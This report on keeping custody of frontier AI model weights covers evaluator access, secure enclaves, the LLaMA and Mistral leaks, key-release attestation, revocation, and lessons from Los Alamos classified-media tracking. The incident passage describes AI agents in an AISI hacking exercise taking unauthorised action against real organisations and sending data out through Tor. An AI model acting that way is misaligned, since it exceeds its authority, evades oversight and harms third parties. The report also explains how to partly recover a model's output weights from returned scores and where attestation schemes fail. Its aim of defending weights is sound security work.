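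AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "in-depth model access" from Anthropic and OpenAI, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute also runs tests in its own research environment with the developers' filters switched off. This doesn't show who holds the weights, because an evaluator can run its test software on its own machines while the model runs on the developer's.

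These arrangements are voluntary. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced testing agreements between CAISI, under its earlier name, and both Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK's AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would hold back new models. The break was only partial, since AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), still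 draws on its own pre-release testing.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If developers had lent the weights each time, they would have had at least 30 more copies to track.

Developers probably do lend some copies. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that many evaluators receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unprotected frontier weights in order to keep its test questions secret. This doesn't rule out loans made for other reasons.

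### Which tests need the weights

Many tests need calculations that use the weights, but the developer's servers can usually do them and return the results.

| Purpose of the test | What the evaluator must be able to do | Does the evaluator need a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the model will help with an attack | Send requests and read the answers | No |
| Measure how likely each answer is | Read the scores the model gives to possible next words | No |
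| Bring out hidden abilities | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data | No, if the developer's servers run the training |
| Look for signs of deception inside the model | Read and change activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculations | No, if the interface exposes them |
| Confirm that the tested model is the released one | Hash both sets of weights | No, if the developer lets the evaluator do it on site |
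| Keep the questions secret from the developer | Run the model where the developer can't see the requests | Yes, or a protected environment |

The tests in the middle rows matter because a model may have abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists fine-tuning among its methods for drawing out such abilities. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internals uncovered dangerous behaviour that questioning had missed.

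An interface that exposes this much can give away part of the model. In a typical language model, the last step multiplies a list *h* of *d* numbers by a table of weights *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *d* is 8,000. Every list of scores *z* is then a combination of the same 8,000 columns of *W*. An evaluator who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete lists can work out *d* and recover *W* up to a change of coordinates. But *W* has 800 million numbers, less than a thousandth of the parameters in a one-trillion-parameter model, so this is far from a usable copy. The developer can make the attack harder by returning only the top few scores.

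An evaluator that did hold weights would have to protect them from the model under test. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and gave the AI agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent sent data out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The behaviour began on 25 July. The security team noticed the traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. No agent broke out of its test environment, and the report mentions no loss of weights. But during those three days, agents could have started sending out any weights stored within their reach. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring. A borrower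 should also keep the weights on machines that the agents don't control.

### Testing a model without taking it away

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has used enclaves to let an evaluator test a model without being able to see it or take it away.

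OpenMined ran its first pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI, using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and questions. After the two organisations reviewed and approved the code, the enclave received the files over an encrypted connection, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of the 28-minute process, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, and the rest was spent getting the two organisations to agree.

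The pilot did not show that either side would trust an enclave with real secrets. In 2026, Google trusted one with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute test it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither institute could see the weights and that Google could not see their questions or the model's answers. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed.

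Trask and colleagues describe the steps:

1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software inside, and each party checks that this is the software it agreed to.
3. Each party uploads its files and code. It may hide parts of the code, but software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
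4. Both parties approve the code, the enclave runs it, and the agreed recipient gets the result.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than this design intends. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that AVERI could not inspect or restrict, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

Keeping custody of the weights was easy in this case because the enclave was in Google's own cloud and the weights never left the company's machines. The evaluators took most of the risk. Custody would be harder for a developer that sent its weights to an enclave in someone else's building.

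Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 processor with 80 GB of memory. The 8-bit version of the hypothetical developer's release 3.1 is 1 TB and would need at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged in January that such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave itself below 5 per cent and see legal agreements and code review as the main delay, but they have not yet run the system on a large cluster.

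Testing a model in an enclave still creates a temporary copy of its weights. The evaluator never holds that copy, so the inventory should name the cloud company as the holder and record when the weights entered the enclave and when the enclave shut down.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, one of the two leaked models that RAND counted, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and approved applicants case by case from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also share it with others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

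Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That description fits Meta's part in the leak, since the company did not mean to publish the weights, but whoever uploaded them did so deliberately.

Meta's list of approved applicants gave it little more than a set of suspects, and the company has never publicly named the source of the leak. Recipients had the same files, so a hash of the leaked copy could not show whose it was. The list also left out anyone who had got the files from an approved colleague or a shared laboratory server.

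The number of recipients may matter more than how carefully the developer checks each one. If each recipient independently has a 1 in 200 chance of passing the files on, the probability of a leak is about 10 per cent with 20 recipients and over 99 per cent with 1,000.

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers had leaked it. The files were a compressed and watermarked version of an older model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

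Mistral could therefore say within days what kind of recipient was responsible, which Meta could not do. Mensch did not explain how he knew, so he may have relied on the customer list, the watermark or a confession. The list could not stop an individual at an approved company from uploading the files. Other users already had their own copies when Mensch commented on the model's page. He did not publicly demand the files' removal, and suggested that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

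### The people behind an approved organisation

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders from a private online forum used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. On 7 April it announced that the model would go to 12 named launch partners, itself included, and around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The outsiders gained access the same day.

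SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the group that gained access worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group worked out the model's web address by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment and training company. They were still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg revealed the unauthorized access. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

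Despite its headline, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes only a leak of access to the model, and no report mentions a loss of weights. Anthropic later described contractors misusing an API key, which appears to be the same incident. Anthropic could end the intrusion by cancelling credentials.

A list of approved organisations does not identify the people at each one who have access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The contractor seems to have had access as a supplier to Anthropic, so even a complete list of launch partners might not have included it.

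A developer that lends weights therefore needs the names of everyone who can access the copy, including subcontractors' staff. Fifty borrowers with 60 people each would mean 3,000 names, too many for the developer to keep current by itself. Each borrower could instead keep its own list, tell the developer how many people are on it, and let an auditor check the names against the accounts on the machine. Each account should belong to one person and expire when the loan ends. Hurel and colleagues list continued access after an evaluation among the main security risks, though they present many of the risks as theoretical, and their examples mostly come from outside evaluation.

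### Terms against passing a model on

A licence for weights can forbid the customer to pass them to anyone else, but the licensor depends mostly on the customer's own reports to know whether it has complied. An audit can confirm that the expected copy is there and may find others on the machines it covers. A request for technical support from an unfamiliar company or a public service whose answers closely resemble the model's would also be a clue. But if the customer gives the files to an affiliate that runs them privately, the licensor may never find out.

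After a leak, the licensor can sue the customer that signed the contract. This gives a large company good reason to control its staff, since it may have to pay for what one employee did. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent for a researcher with few assets, or for someone who expects to stay anonymous.

A stranger who downloads the files has signed no agreement with the licensor, so the licensor would need some other legal claim, and the obvious ones are uncertain. Copyright may not protect numbers that an algorithm produced. Trade-secret law protects information only while it stays secret, so a claim becomes harder to sustain the longer a model circulates in public. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent take-down requests to websites, but these could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

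Terms are easier to enforce if they apply before anything goes wrong. The developer can refuse to send the files until the borrower has named the machines, the people and any subcontractors. It can also give each borrower a differently marked copy. A customer waiting for the next version has a reason to keep to the terms, but an evaluator may need a model only once, so a witness should watch the evaluator delete it on the last day of the test.

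## Encrypting the weights and controlling the keys

A developer can keep some control over a copy in someone else's building by encrypting the weights before sending them and controlling which machines receive the key. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can restore it. The encrypted files may still spread to backups and caches that the developer doesn't know about, but nobody can run the model from them without the key. The developer can then focus its inventory on the keys and the machines that have received them.

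Encryption would have helped with the cloud partner whose storage software copied release 3.1 to a second region and a subcontractor's vault. The developer still wouldn't have known about the two copies, but they would have been unusable. The partner couldn't have started its new serving cluster on day 20 without asking for a key, so the developer would have heard about the cluster that day instead of ten days later. If the developer uses a separate key for each version at each outside location, every key matches one inventory entry. The list of machines may still be long, but the developer can compile most of it from key requests, because each machine has to make one before it can run the model.

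Encrypting files on disk isn't enough, because a processor has to decrypt the weights to use them. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then copy them from memory. Nvidia has published a design for machines in customers' own buildings that makes the weights readable only inside a protected area of the machine, like the enclaves that OpenMined used for testing. Companies first marketed this technology, called confidential computing, mostly as a way to protect customers' data. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats protecting the model as a separate aspect of the same problem.

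Encryption also has the drawback that the key is small, whereas the size of the weights slows down a thief. A typical key is only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which a person could write on a slip of paper. RAND's suggested output limit of 1 GB a month for each researcher would let through 31 million such keys. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs only one key, so the developer should keep guarding the files as well as the key.

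### One key release, step by step

Suppose a bank has a licence to run release 3.1 on its own servers. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the software that may receive the key. It loads the key and the policy onto a key server. In the order given in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the following then happens each time one of the bank's machines starts the model:

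1. The machine asks for a challenge, a random number that the key server will accept only once.
2. The machine's main processor and its AI processors (GPUs) sign a report of their hardware and software. This is the attestation.
3. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates, that the challenge is fresh, and that the software is on the approved list.
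4. The key server seals the model's key so that only this machine can open it, and sends it.
5. The key server logs the release.

The report describes the software by its measurement, which is a hash of what the machine has loaded. If *c* is the challenge, *m* is the measurement and *p* is a temporary public key that the machine has just created, the chip produces

*s* = Sign(*c*, *m*, *p*).

Anyone can encrypt a message with *p*, but only the machine that created *p* can decrypt it. Each of the three values prevents a different kind of cheating. Without *c*, the bank could save a good report, change the software and then send the old report. Without *m*, any software on a genuine chip could receive the key. Without *p*, a dishonest employee could forward a genuine machine's report and receive the key on a laptop.

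The main processor and the GPUs both have to report, because a GPU's report can't cover the whole machine. According to Intel, a GPU's protected area relies on the main processor to establish that the area can be trusted and to manage the data that flows between the two.

### What the log shows

A log entry is good evidence that a machine with valid chip signatures and approved software received the key to release 3.1 at a certain time. It doesn't show which building the machine was in, unless the developer recorded where each chip was installed. It also doesn't show how many encrypted files exist or what the machine did after receiving the key.

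A refused request for a key can be more informative than a granted one. In Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a refusal identifies the key, the policy version and the requester. If a machine unknown to the developer requests the bank's key, the encrypted files have probably been moved or copied. This catches careless administrators better than thieves, who have no reason to request the key.

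If the hypothetical developer applied the same system to its own service, the 2,000 replicas it restarts every morning would produce 60,000 entries in a 30-day month, nearly all of them for routine releases. Staff would have to filter out entries for machines they already know and look into the rest.

The log is also only as reliable as whoever runs the key server. In Nvidia's design, the server is on the customer's premises. If the bank's staff run it, they control the record the developer relies on. The developer could run it, but the bank's service would then depend on the developer's systems and the connection to them. A compromise is to leave the server at the bank, appoint an independent administrator, and send the developer the latest value of the log's hash chain every hour.

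### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open format for these arrangements called the Weight Custody Manifest. It consists of a preview specification, a software kit and a public set of tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that the format "protects the model from the customer."

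Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the manifest as a file that identifies a set of weights and contains the policy for releasing their key, including the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence required. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it. The server must also be set up in advance to trust a particular manifest. Otherwise a customer could write a lenient policy, sign it with its own keys and present it as genuine. A developer can link the manifest to an OpenSSF model signature, which connects the right to unlock the weights with the record of who published them.

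OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. These are the company's own results, and a single H100 has far too little memory to hold a frontier model.

The public tests are more limited. All 91 use synthetic evidence, meaning that software generates the reports that real chips would sign, and they skip the cryptographic check of GPUs. They cover signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived versions. For his article, Siddique ran the public example with a placeholder key. The server released the key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version because that version's measurement wasn't on the list.

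The public tests show that the rules work as OPAQUE intended when the inputs are genuine. They can't show that a customer's machine would keep the weights secret, and Siddique calls the test run a self-test rather than an independent certification. Before using the format, a developer would need to repeat the exchange on the machines that would receive its weights, preferably with a tester who doesn't work for OPAQUE.

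### What the developer has to take on trust

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the people in such a deployment by what each can access. The operator runs the machines but shouldn't see the weights or the keys, even with full administrative rights. The design is meant to stop the operator from reading the protected memory and to stop an intruder from taking readable weights off a disk. Nvidia excludes from the threat model physical attacks, faulty software inside the protected area, a compromised key-server administrator, and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use.

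The assumptions matter for an inventory because most failures would leave the log looking normal.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | What the key server's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker certifies only genuine chips | An unprotected computer passes as a protected one | A normal release |
| The chips' signing keys are secret | An attacker signs false reports | A normal release |
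| Nobody tampers with the machine | Its owner reads the weights or extracts a chip's key | A normal release |
| The approved software has no way to export weights | The software writes them to an ordinary disk | A normal release |
| The key server's administrator is honest | The administrator gives the key to someone outside the policy | Whatever the administrator leaves in it |

A developer cannot easily avoid trusting the chip makers. In one arrangement Intel describes, Intel's verification service sends a GPU's report to Nvidia, which checks it. The developer therefore relies on Nvidia both to make the chip properly and to confirm that it is genuine. Both companies would lose a lot of business if they were caught certifying fakes, but a developer worried about the most capable states would also have to consider whether a government could compel or infiltrate them.

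The developer chooses the software, so it has more control over this part. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. As Siddique puts it, an approved application with an export function "still has that function." Every update changes the measurement, so someone has to approve the new version. If the old version had a security flaw, they also have to remove it from the approved list, or a customer could reinstall it and still receive the key.

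The assumption that chips resist physical tampering is the weakest, because researchers have already broken it. Pogorelec reports that physical attacks on confidential computing chips are documented, and that OPAQUE refers users to that research instead of claiming to have solved the problem. A key server can't distinguish a signature made by a chip from one made with a key extracted from that chip. The customer, whom the scheme is supposed to restrain, owns the building and so has the time and privacy to attempt such an attack.

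Separate keys don't help much here. If the developer supplies release 3.1 to ten organisations under ten keys, an attacker who breaks into one organisation's machine gets only that organisation's key. But the machine also contains the decrypted weights, which are the same for all ten.

The scheme still makes theft much harder. Without it, any administrator at the bank could copy the weights in an afternoon. If the software is sound, a thief would need physical access and specialist skill, and would probably have to take a machine out of service for a while, which colleagues might notice. That may be enough for a bank with a reputation to protect, but it would be a poor basis for sending a dangerous model to a government that badly wanted the weights.

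### Revocation

A developer can cut off the bank by telling the key server to stop releasing the key. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls this emergency disablement and requires a record of who ordered it, why, and what it affected. A chip maker can also revoke the certificate of a chip whose signing key has leaked, so that key servers reject the chip's reports.

Both kinds of revocation only block future key releases. A machine that already has the key doesn't need to request it again until it restarts, and it may run for months before then. During that time, it could keep using the decrypted weights in its memory, while the log would correctly show no key releases since the cut-off.

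The Weight Custody Manifest deals with this by making permission temporary. The machine must renew its permission at fixed intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. If the bank's machines renew every *R* hours and the developer revokes permission at a random moment, each machine keeps running for another *R*/2 hours on average and *R* hours at most. With daily renewal, the average would be 12 hours.

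Renewing more often shortens the gap but makes the service more fragile. Suppose the key server fails for six hours and the machines' renewal times are spread evenly. A quarter of the machines would come due during the failure and stop if they renewed daily, and all of them would if they renewed hourly. A hospital or an army might reasonably refuse to accept that risk.

Renewal also relies on the approved software to enforce the expiry. Siddique warns that changing a program's status to "expired" doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory, and that the machine needs a suitable time source. Someone who could set the clock back might postpone the expiry. No form of revocation works on weights that an attacker has already extracted.

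The key server also needs current lists of revoked chips, which somebody has to bring into a site with no network connection. In Nvidia's design, verification fails if this information is missing or out of date. That is the safer choice, but a late delivery could prevent a working machine from restarting.

When a contract ends for good, the developer can destroy the key. Every file encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including backups at a subcontractor that the developer has no right to inspect. Instead of searching for an unknown number of files, the developer only has to find the copies of one key, most of which should be on the key server and its backups. This is probably the greatest practical benefit of encryption for an inventory, though the developer can't prove that nobody else kept the key.

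### Why a lost encrypted copy stays in the inventory

If the bank loses a disk of encrypted weights, the developer should keep the entry open and mark the copy as missing, even if the finder can't run the model yet. The finder can keep the disk, and the key may leak later through a break-in at the key server or an old backup. The encryption may also turn out to be weaker than anyone thought.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their tests of unreleased models had independently turned up weaknesses in some of the encryption and signing methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are mathematical and as old as the methods themselves, so some files and messages were never as safe as their owners believed.

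The companies say that the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public or affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They don't name the affected algorithms or describe their methods. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems sooner.

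A developer therefore can't tell from the statement whether its encrypted weights are at risk. The post-quantum standards replace the methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, not the ciphers that scramble large files. This suggests that sealing the key (step 4) and signing the chips' reports (step 2) are more likely to be weak points than encrypting the weights. If the sealing method failed, someone who had recorded the bank's network traffic could recover the key and open a disk stolen years before. An attacker could also forge a chip's report and ask for the key directly if the signing method failed.

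Ciphers for large files also come under attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used such cipher. The reduced version scrambles the data fewer times than the full one. The researchers also significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, so newer methods are not always safer. Neither result affected any system in use.

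Changing to a stronger method protects only the copies that the developer can still reach. It can re-encrypt its own archive and send the bank new files, but the missing disk will keep its old encryption. The inventory should record which methods protected each copy and its key, and when, so that after an announcement like December's the developer can quickly find the affected entries without searching old contracts.

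How long a developer should keep a missing copy on the list depends on the model. Most commercial models will probably lose their value before anyone breaks a good cipher, and the European code's exemption for surpassed models would let a developer close the entry. A developer should be slower to rely on that exemption for a model that can help with biological weapons, since its help doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears.

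### RAND's stricter design

RAND's plan for secure inference data centres avoids the problem of a customer who owns the machines by keeping the weights in a purpose-built facility with restricted physical access, where users send their requests. The plan divides the system into strictly separated parts, each with only the features it needs. It uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification, for the most critical components and the protocols that connect the parts.

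A developer using the Weight Custody Manifest has to trust a chip in a building that it doesn't control. In RAND's design, guards and walls make tampering with the chip much harder, but the developer still has to trust the people who build and run the site. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so it doesn't protect against a bribed technician with permission to enter. However, a few such sites would add only a few entries to the inventory, and the fixed software would leave little reason to make new copies.

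These restrictions rule out most customers. A bank that wants frequent updates and connections to its other systems, for example, would find the site close to useless. RAND recommends the design for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed designs and prototypes as next steps. Meanwhile, a developer could keep its most dangerous model on its own isolated machines and send customers encrypted copies of weaker models, which would do less harm if someone broke the chip's security.

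## How classified items are tracked and how the tracking has failed

The US government has tracked secret documents, computer disks and encryption keys for decades, and official inquiries have described in detail how that tracking has failed. The strictest US rules require a separate record for every copy, as an inventory of model weights could. The government no longer tracks most classified documents this way, because counting millions of them took a lot of work.

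### Top Secret documents

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and Top Secret material has the strictest general rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* requires a company that holds Top Secret material for the government to appoint control officials to receive it, send it and record who has access. Staff number each item and write the copy number on the document and on all related paperwork. Every transfer needs a receipt, even within the company, and sending an item elsewhere requires the government's written permission. The company must inventory the material every year. Two authorised people must destroy any item that is no longer kept, and the company keeps the destruction record for two years.

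The rules for drafts are less strict. The author dates and marks them, and destroys them when they are no longer useful. A Top Secret draft needs a full record only once it is finished, leaves the site or is more than 180 days old. A developer could treat training checkpoints the same way and require staff to register or delete them after a fixed period, though 180 days would be far too long for a complete model.

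The rule exempts Top Secret material on an approved classified computer system from individual numbering, but the company must still control it and account for who has access. Numbering every backup and cached copy would be impractical, so a weights inventory also works better with one entry for each controlled location.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding* sets a looser rule for government agencies. They must keep records of inventory and copying only if their locks, computer controls and staff vetting are not enough to deter and detect unauthorised access. An agency with adequate safeguards can therefore keep thousands of Secret documents in a vault without a list of them. Recipients must acknowledge receipt of Top Secret and Secret material, but of Confidential material only when it goes to a foreign government. Some offices have stricter rules. The White House science office's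 own section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires its records to show the number and distribution of all Top Secret documents, "including any reproduced copies".

### Encryption keys

The armed forces have a separate, stricter system for encryption keys and the equipment that uses them. Suppose an Army depot sends a unit a sealed package containing a Top Secret key with serial number 117.

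1. The depot lists the key's short title, edition, quantity and serial number on a standard form.
2. The unit's custodian, a named person who answers for everything in the account, checks the package against the form. Two people sign for it.
3. The unit returns the original form to the depot, files a copy and sends another to a central office of record, as a U.S. Army pamphlet instructs.
4. Staff check the key daily or at every change of shift, and the custodian records any transfer. U.S. Army training material makes the custodian responsible for each item from receipt to final disposal.
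5. At set intervals, the custodian counts the whole account, and the central office compares the result with its own list.
6. When a new key replaces number 117, two people destroy the old one and sign a report. The central office can then remove it from the unit's account.

The U.S. Air Force (1997) required two-person handling of all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them, so that nobody would be alone with either. The U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS for COs Handbook* gives commanding officers checklists for spot checks of receipts, inventories and destruction reports. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E* (2017) warns that people who break the rules could be prosecuted under the espionage laws.

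The central office in effect keeps a possession registry. It has the receipt for key number 117, so it will notice if the custodian leaves that key off the next inventory.

The central office would not notice if someone copied the key and put the original back. The armed forces limit the damage by replacing keys on a schedule, so a stolen key cannot unlock messages encrypted with later keys. This does not work for weights, because a stolen model runs just as well after the developer has released a better one.

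### Why the government stopped counting Secret documents

The Energy Department, which owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories, relaxed its accounting rules for classified documents in 1991 and 1992. In 1998 it ended formal accounting even for Top Secret material. It was following executive orders and the practice of other agencies, according to *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000), a review by the department's independent oversight office.

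The changes saved time and money. Staff no longer had to log receipts, ask permission to make a copy or mark each copy, and laboratories no longer had to conduct inventories that could cover millions of documents. The review did not estimate the savings in dollars, but it reported that one laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, had about a million classified documents, of which about 5,000 were still in a formal accounting system. If checking a document takes one minute, one person would need more than eight years of working time to check all million, and about two weeks to check the 5,000.

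The laboratories made these savings but generally could no longer tell whether a document was missing, who had last had it or whether somebody had destroyed it. In March 1999 the directors of all three weapons laboratories asked the department to bring back accounting for Secret and Top Secret nuclear weapons data. They said counterintelligence investigations were much harder when nobody could establish who had seen a particular design. Their request carries some weight because their own staff would have had to do the extra work.

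The oversight office also recommended restoring the system, but only for certain types of information. The cost was a good reason to stop counting a million documents of widely varying importance, but a much weaker reason to stop counting the few thousand that mattered most. Checking the hypothetical developer's 416 entries at the same rate would take about seven hours, and software could do most of the work.

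### The hard drives behind the copier

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos National Laboratory, an employee went to a vault to rescue a kit belonging to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear terrorism. A locked bag in the kit should have contained two hard drives, but it was empty. The employee filled it with drives from another kit and took it to a fireproof vault, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000). The fire closed the laboratory the next day.

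Each missing drive was about the size of a deck of cards, and the data on them could have helped a hostile group or country develop a nuclear weapon. Laboratory rules required staff to report the loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear about it for more than three weeks. The energy secretary asked two former members of Congress to find out why. According to their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), some employees did not consider the drives missing until 30 May, when they established that another laboratory had not borrowed them. A sign-out sheet would have shown this in minutes. Management rejected the employees' excuse.

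Investigators found the drives behind a photocopier on 16 June, in an area they had already searched, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). By then the drives had been missing for at least six weeks, and quite possibly since January. Baker and Hamilton could not determine who had moved them or where they had been. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that July, lawmakers heard that 26 people had unrestricted access to the vault and could take the drives without leaving a written record. The vault had no log of when those people came and went.

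The drives contained Secret information, which the department had stopped counting. The department thus treated a drive with an enormous collection of weapons data much like a single document. Baker and Hamilton argued that such a collection needed stronger protection than any one document in it. The oversight office pointed out that staff had discovered the loss because of a fire, not through an inventory.

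The FBI verified that these were the missing drives, but recovering them did not establish whether anyone had copied them. One witness told Congress that recent limits on moving large files had made copying at the laboratory impossible, but those limits would not have prevented copying elsewhere. Baker and Hamilton recommended considering bar codes, sign-out procedures and encryption, among other measures. The first two would have revealed the loss sooner, but only encryption would have protected the data while the drives were missing.

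### The disks that never existed

In June 2000 the department ordered its laboratories to account individually for disks and drives with large collections of weapons data. Los Alamos had bar codes by 2004 but still had trouble keeping track of its classified items. In December 2003 it could not find ten classified disks. Officials said staff might have destroyed them without logging it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

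On 7 July 2004 the laboratory reported two more disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student. The director, Pete Nanos, suspended almost all work on 16 July. The department then ordered its other sites to stop using such disks and drives until they had counted them.

Nanos explained the cause in testimony at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). A custodian had issued bar codes for new disks and entered them in the database straight away. The employee who received the bar codes did not realise that they had to be accounted for and destroyed them without telling the custodian, so the database listed two disks that nobody had made. An inventory in April 2004 should have exposed the mistake, but the staff responsible did not carry it out properly and falsified the record.

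Separate investigations by the department and the FBI concluded that the disks had never existed. Mason's *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* quotes a January 2005 memo, written six months after the alarm, in which the deputy energy secretary reported this finding. A false entry takes a lot of work to resolve because it looks like a theft, which investigators have to rule out first.

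Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found neither figure accurate, mainly because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown. Both estimates also include months of safety reviews unrelated to disks. Most office work resumed within about a month, but some hazardous work did not fully resume until May 2005.

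The other sites provide better evidence of what a count costs. They reported spending $13.2 million, mostly on counting disks and drives, entering them in tracking systems, destroying unused ones, writing procedures and training staff. Livermore spent $4.7 million of that. Most of these figures are estimates that GAO could not verify, but even the lower estimate for the Los Alamos shutdown is nine times the other sites' total.

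The government also cut the University of California's fee for running Los Alamos by $5.8 million out of a possible $8.7 million. NNSA called it the largest fee reduction it had ever imposed on a national laboratory. The laboratory dismissed three employees and suspended four without pay. Falsifying an inventory deserves punishment, but Baker and Hamilton had warned in 2000 that a "zero tolerance" policy discouraged people from reporting security incidents. A custodian who finds a bar code with no disk should be able to report it without risking dismissal.

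### Fewer disks and fewer people

Los Alamos responded by moving its classified disks and drives into a small number of libraries.

| | Before the reforms | March 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Disks and drives | More than 80,000 | 20,074 |
| Rooms where staff stored them | 733 | 37 |
| People with direct daily access | More than 4,500 | About 40 custodians |

Even the starting number is uncertain. Nanos said the total had peaked at more than 80,000, while Linton Brooks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the same hearing that it had been over 90,000 in January 2004. The laboratory told GAO that it had destroyed about 15,000 items and had about 20,000 left. Those figures account for only 35,000 items, so at least 45,000 more must have left the count in some other way. Staff may have destroyed many of them before the shutdown or found that the items did not need individual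 tracking.

Changing who did the work probably mattered as much as the smaller numbers. Many of the old custodians had worked part-time, with little training or authority, for the teams whose disks they were supposed to control. The new ones worked full-time and reported to the security division. They checked disks out to trained borrowers and reconciled each day's transactions. The laboratory also began holding unannounced inventories.

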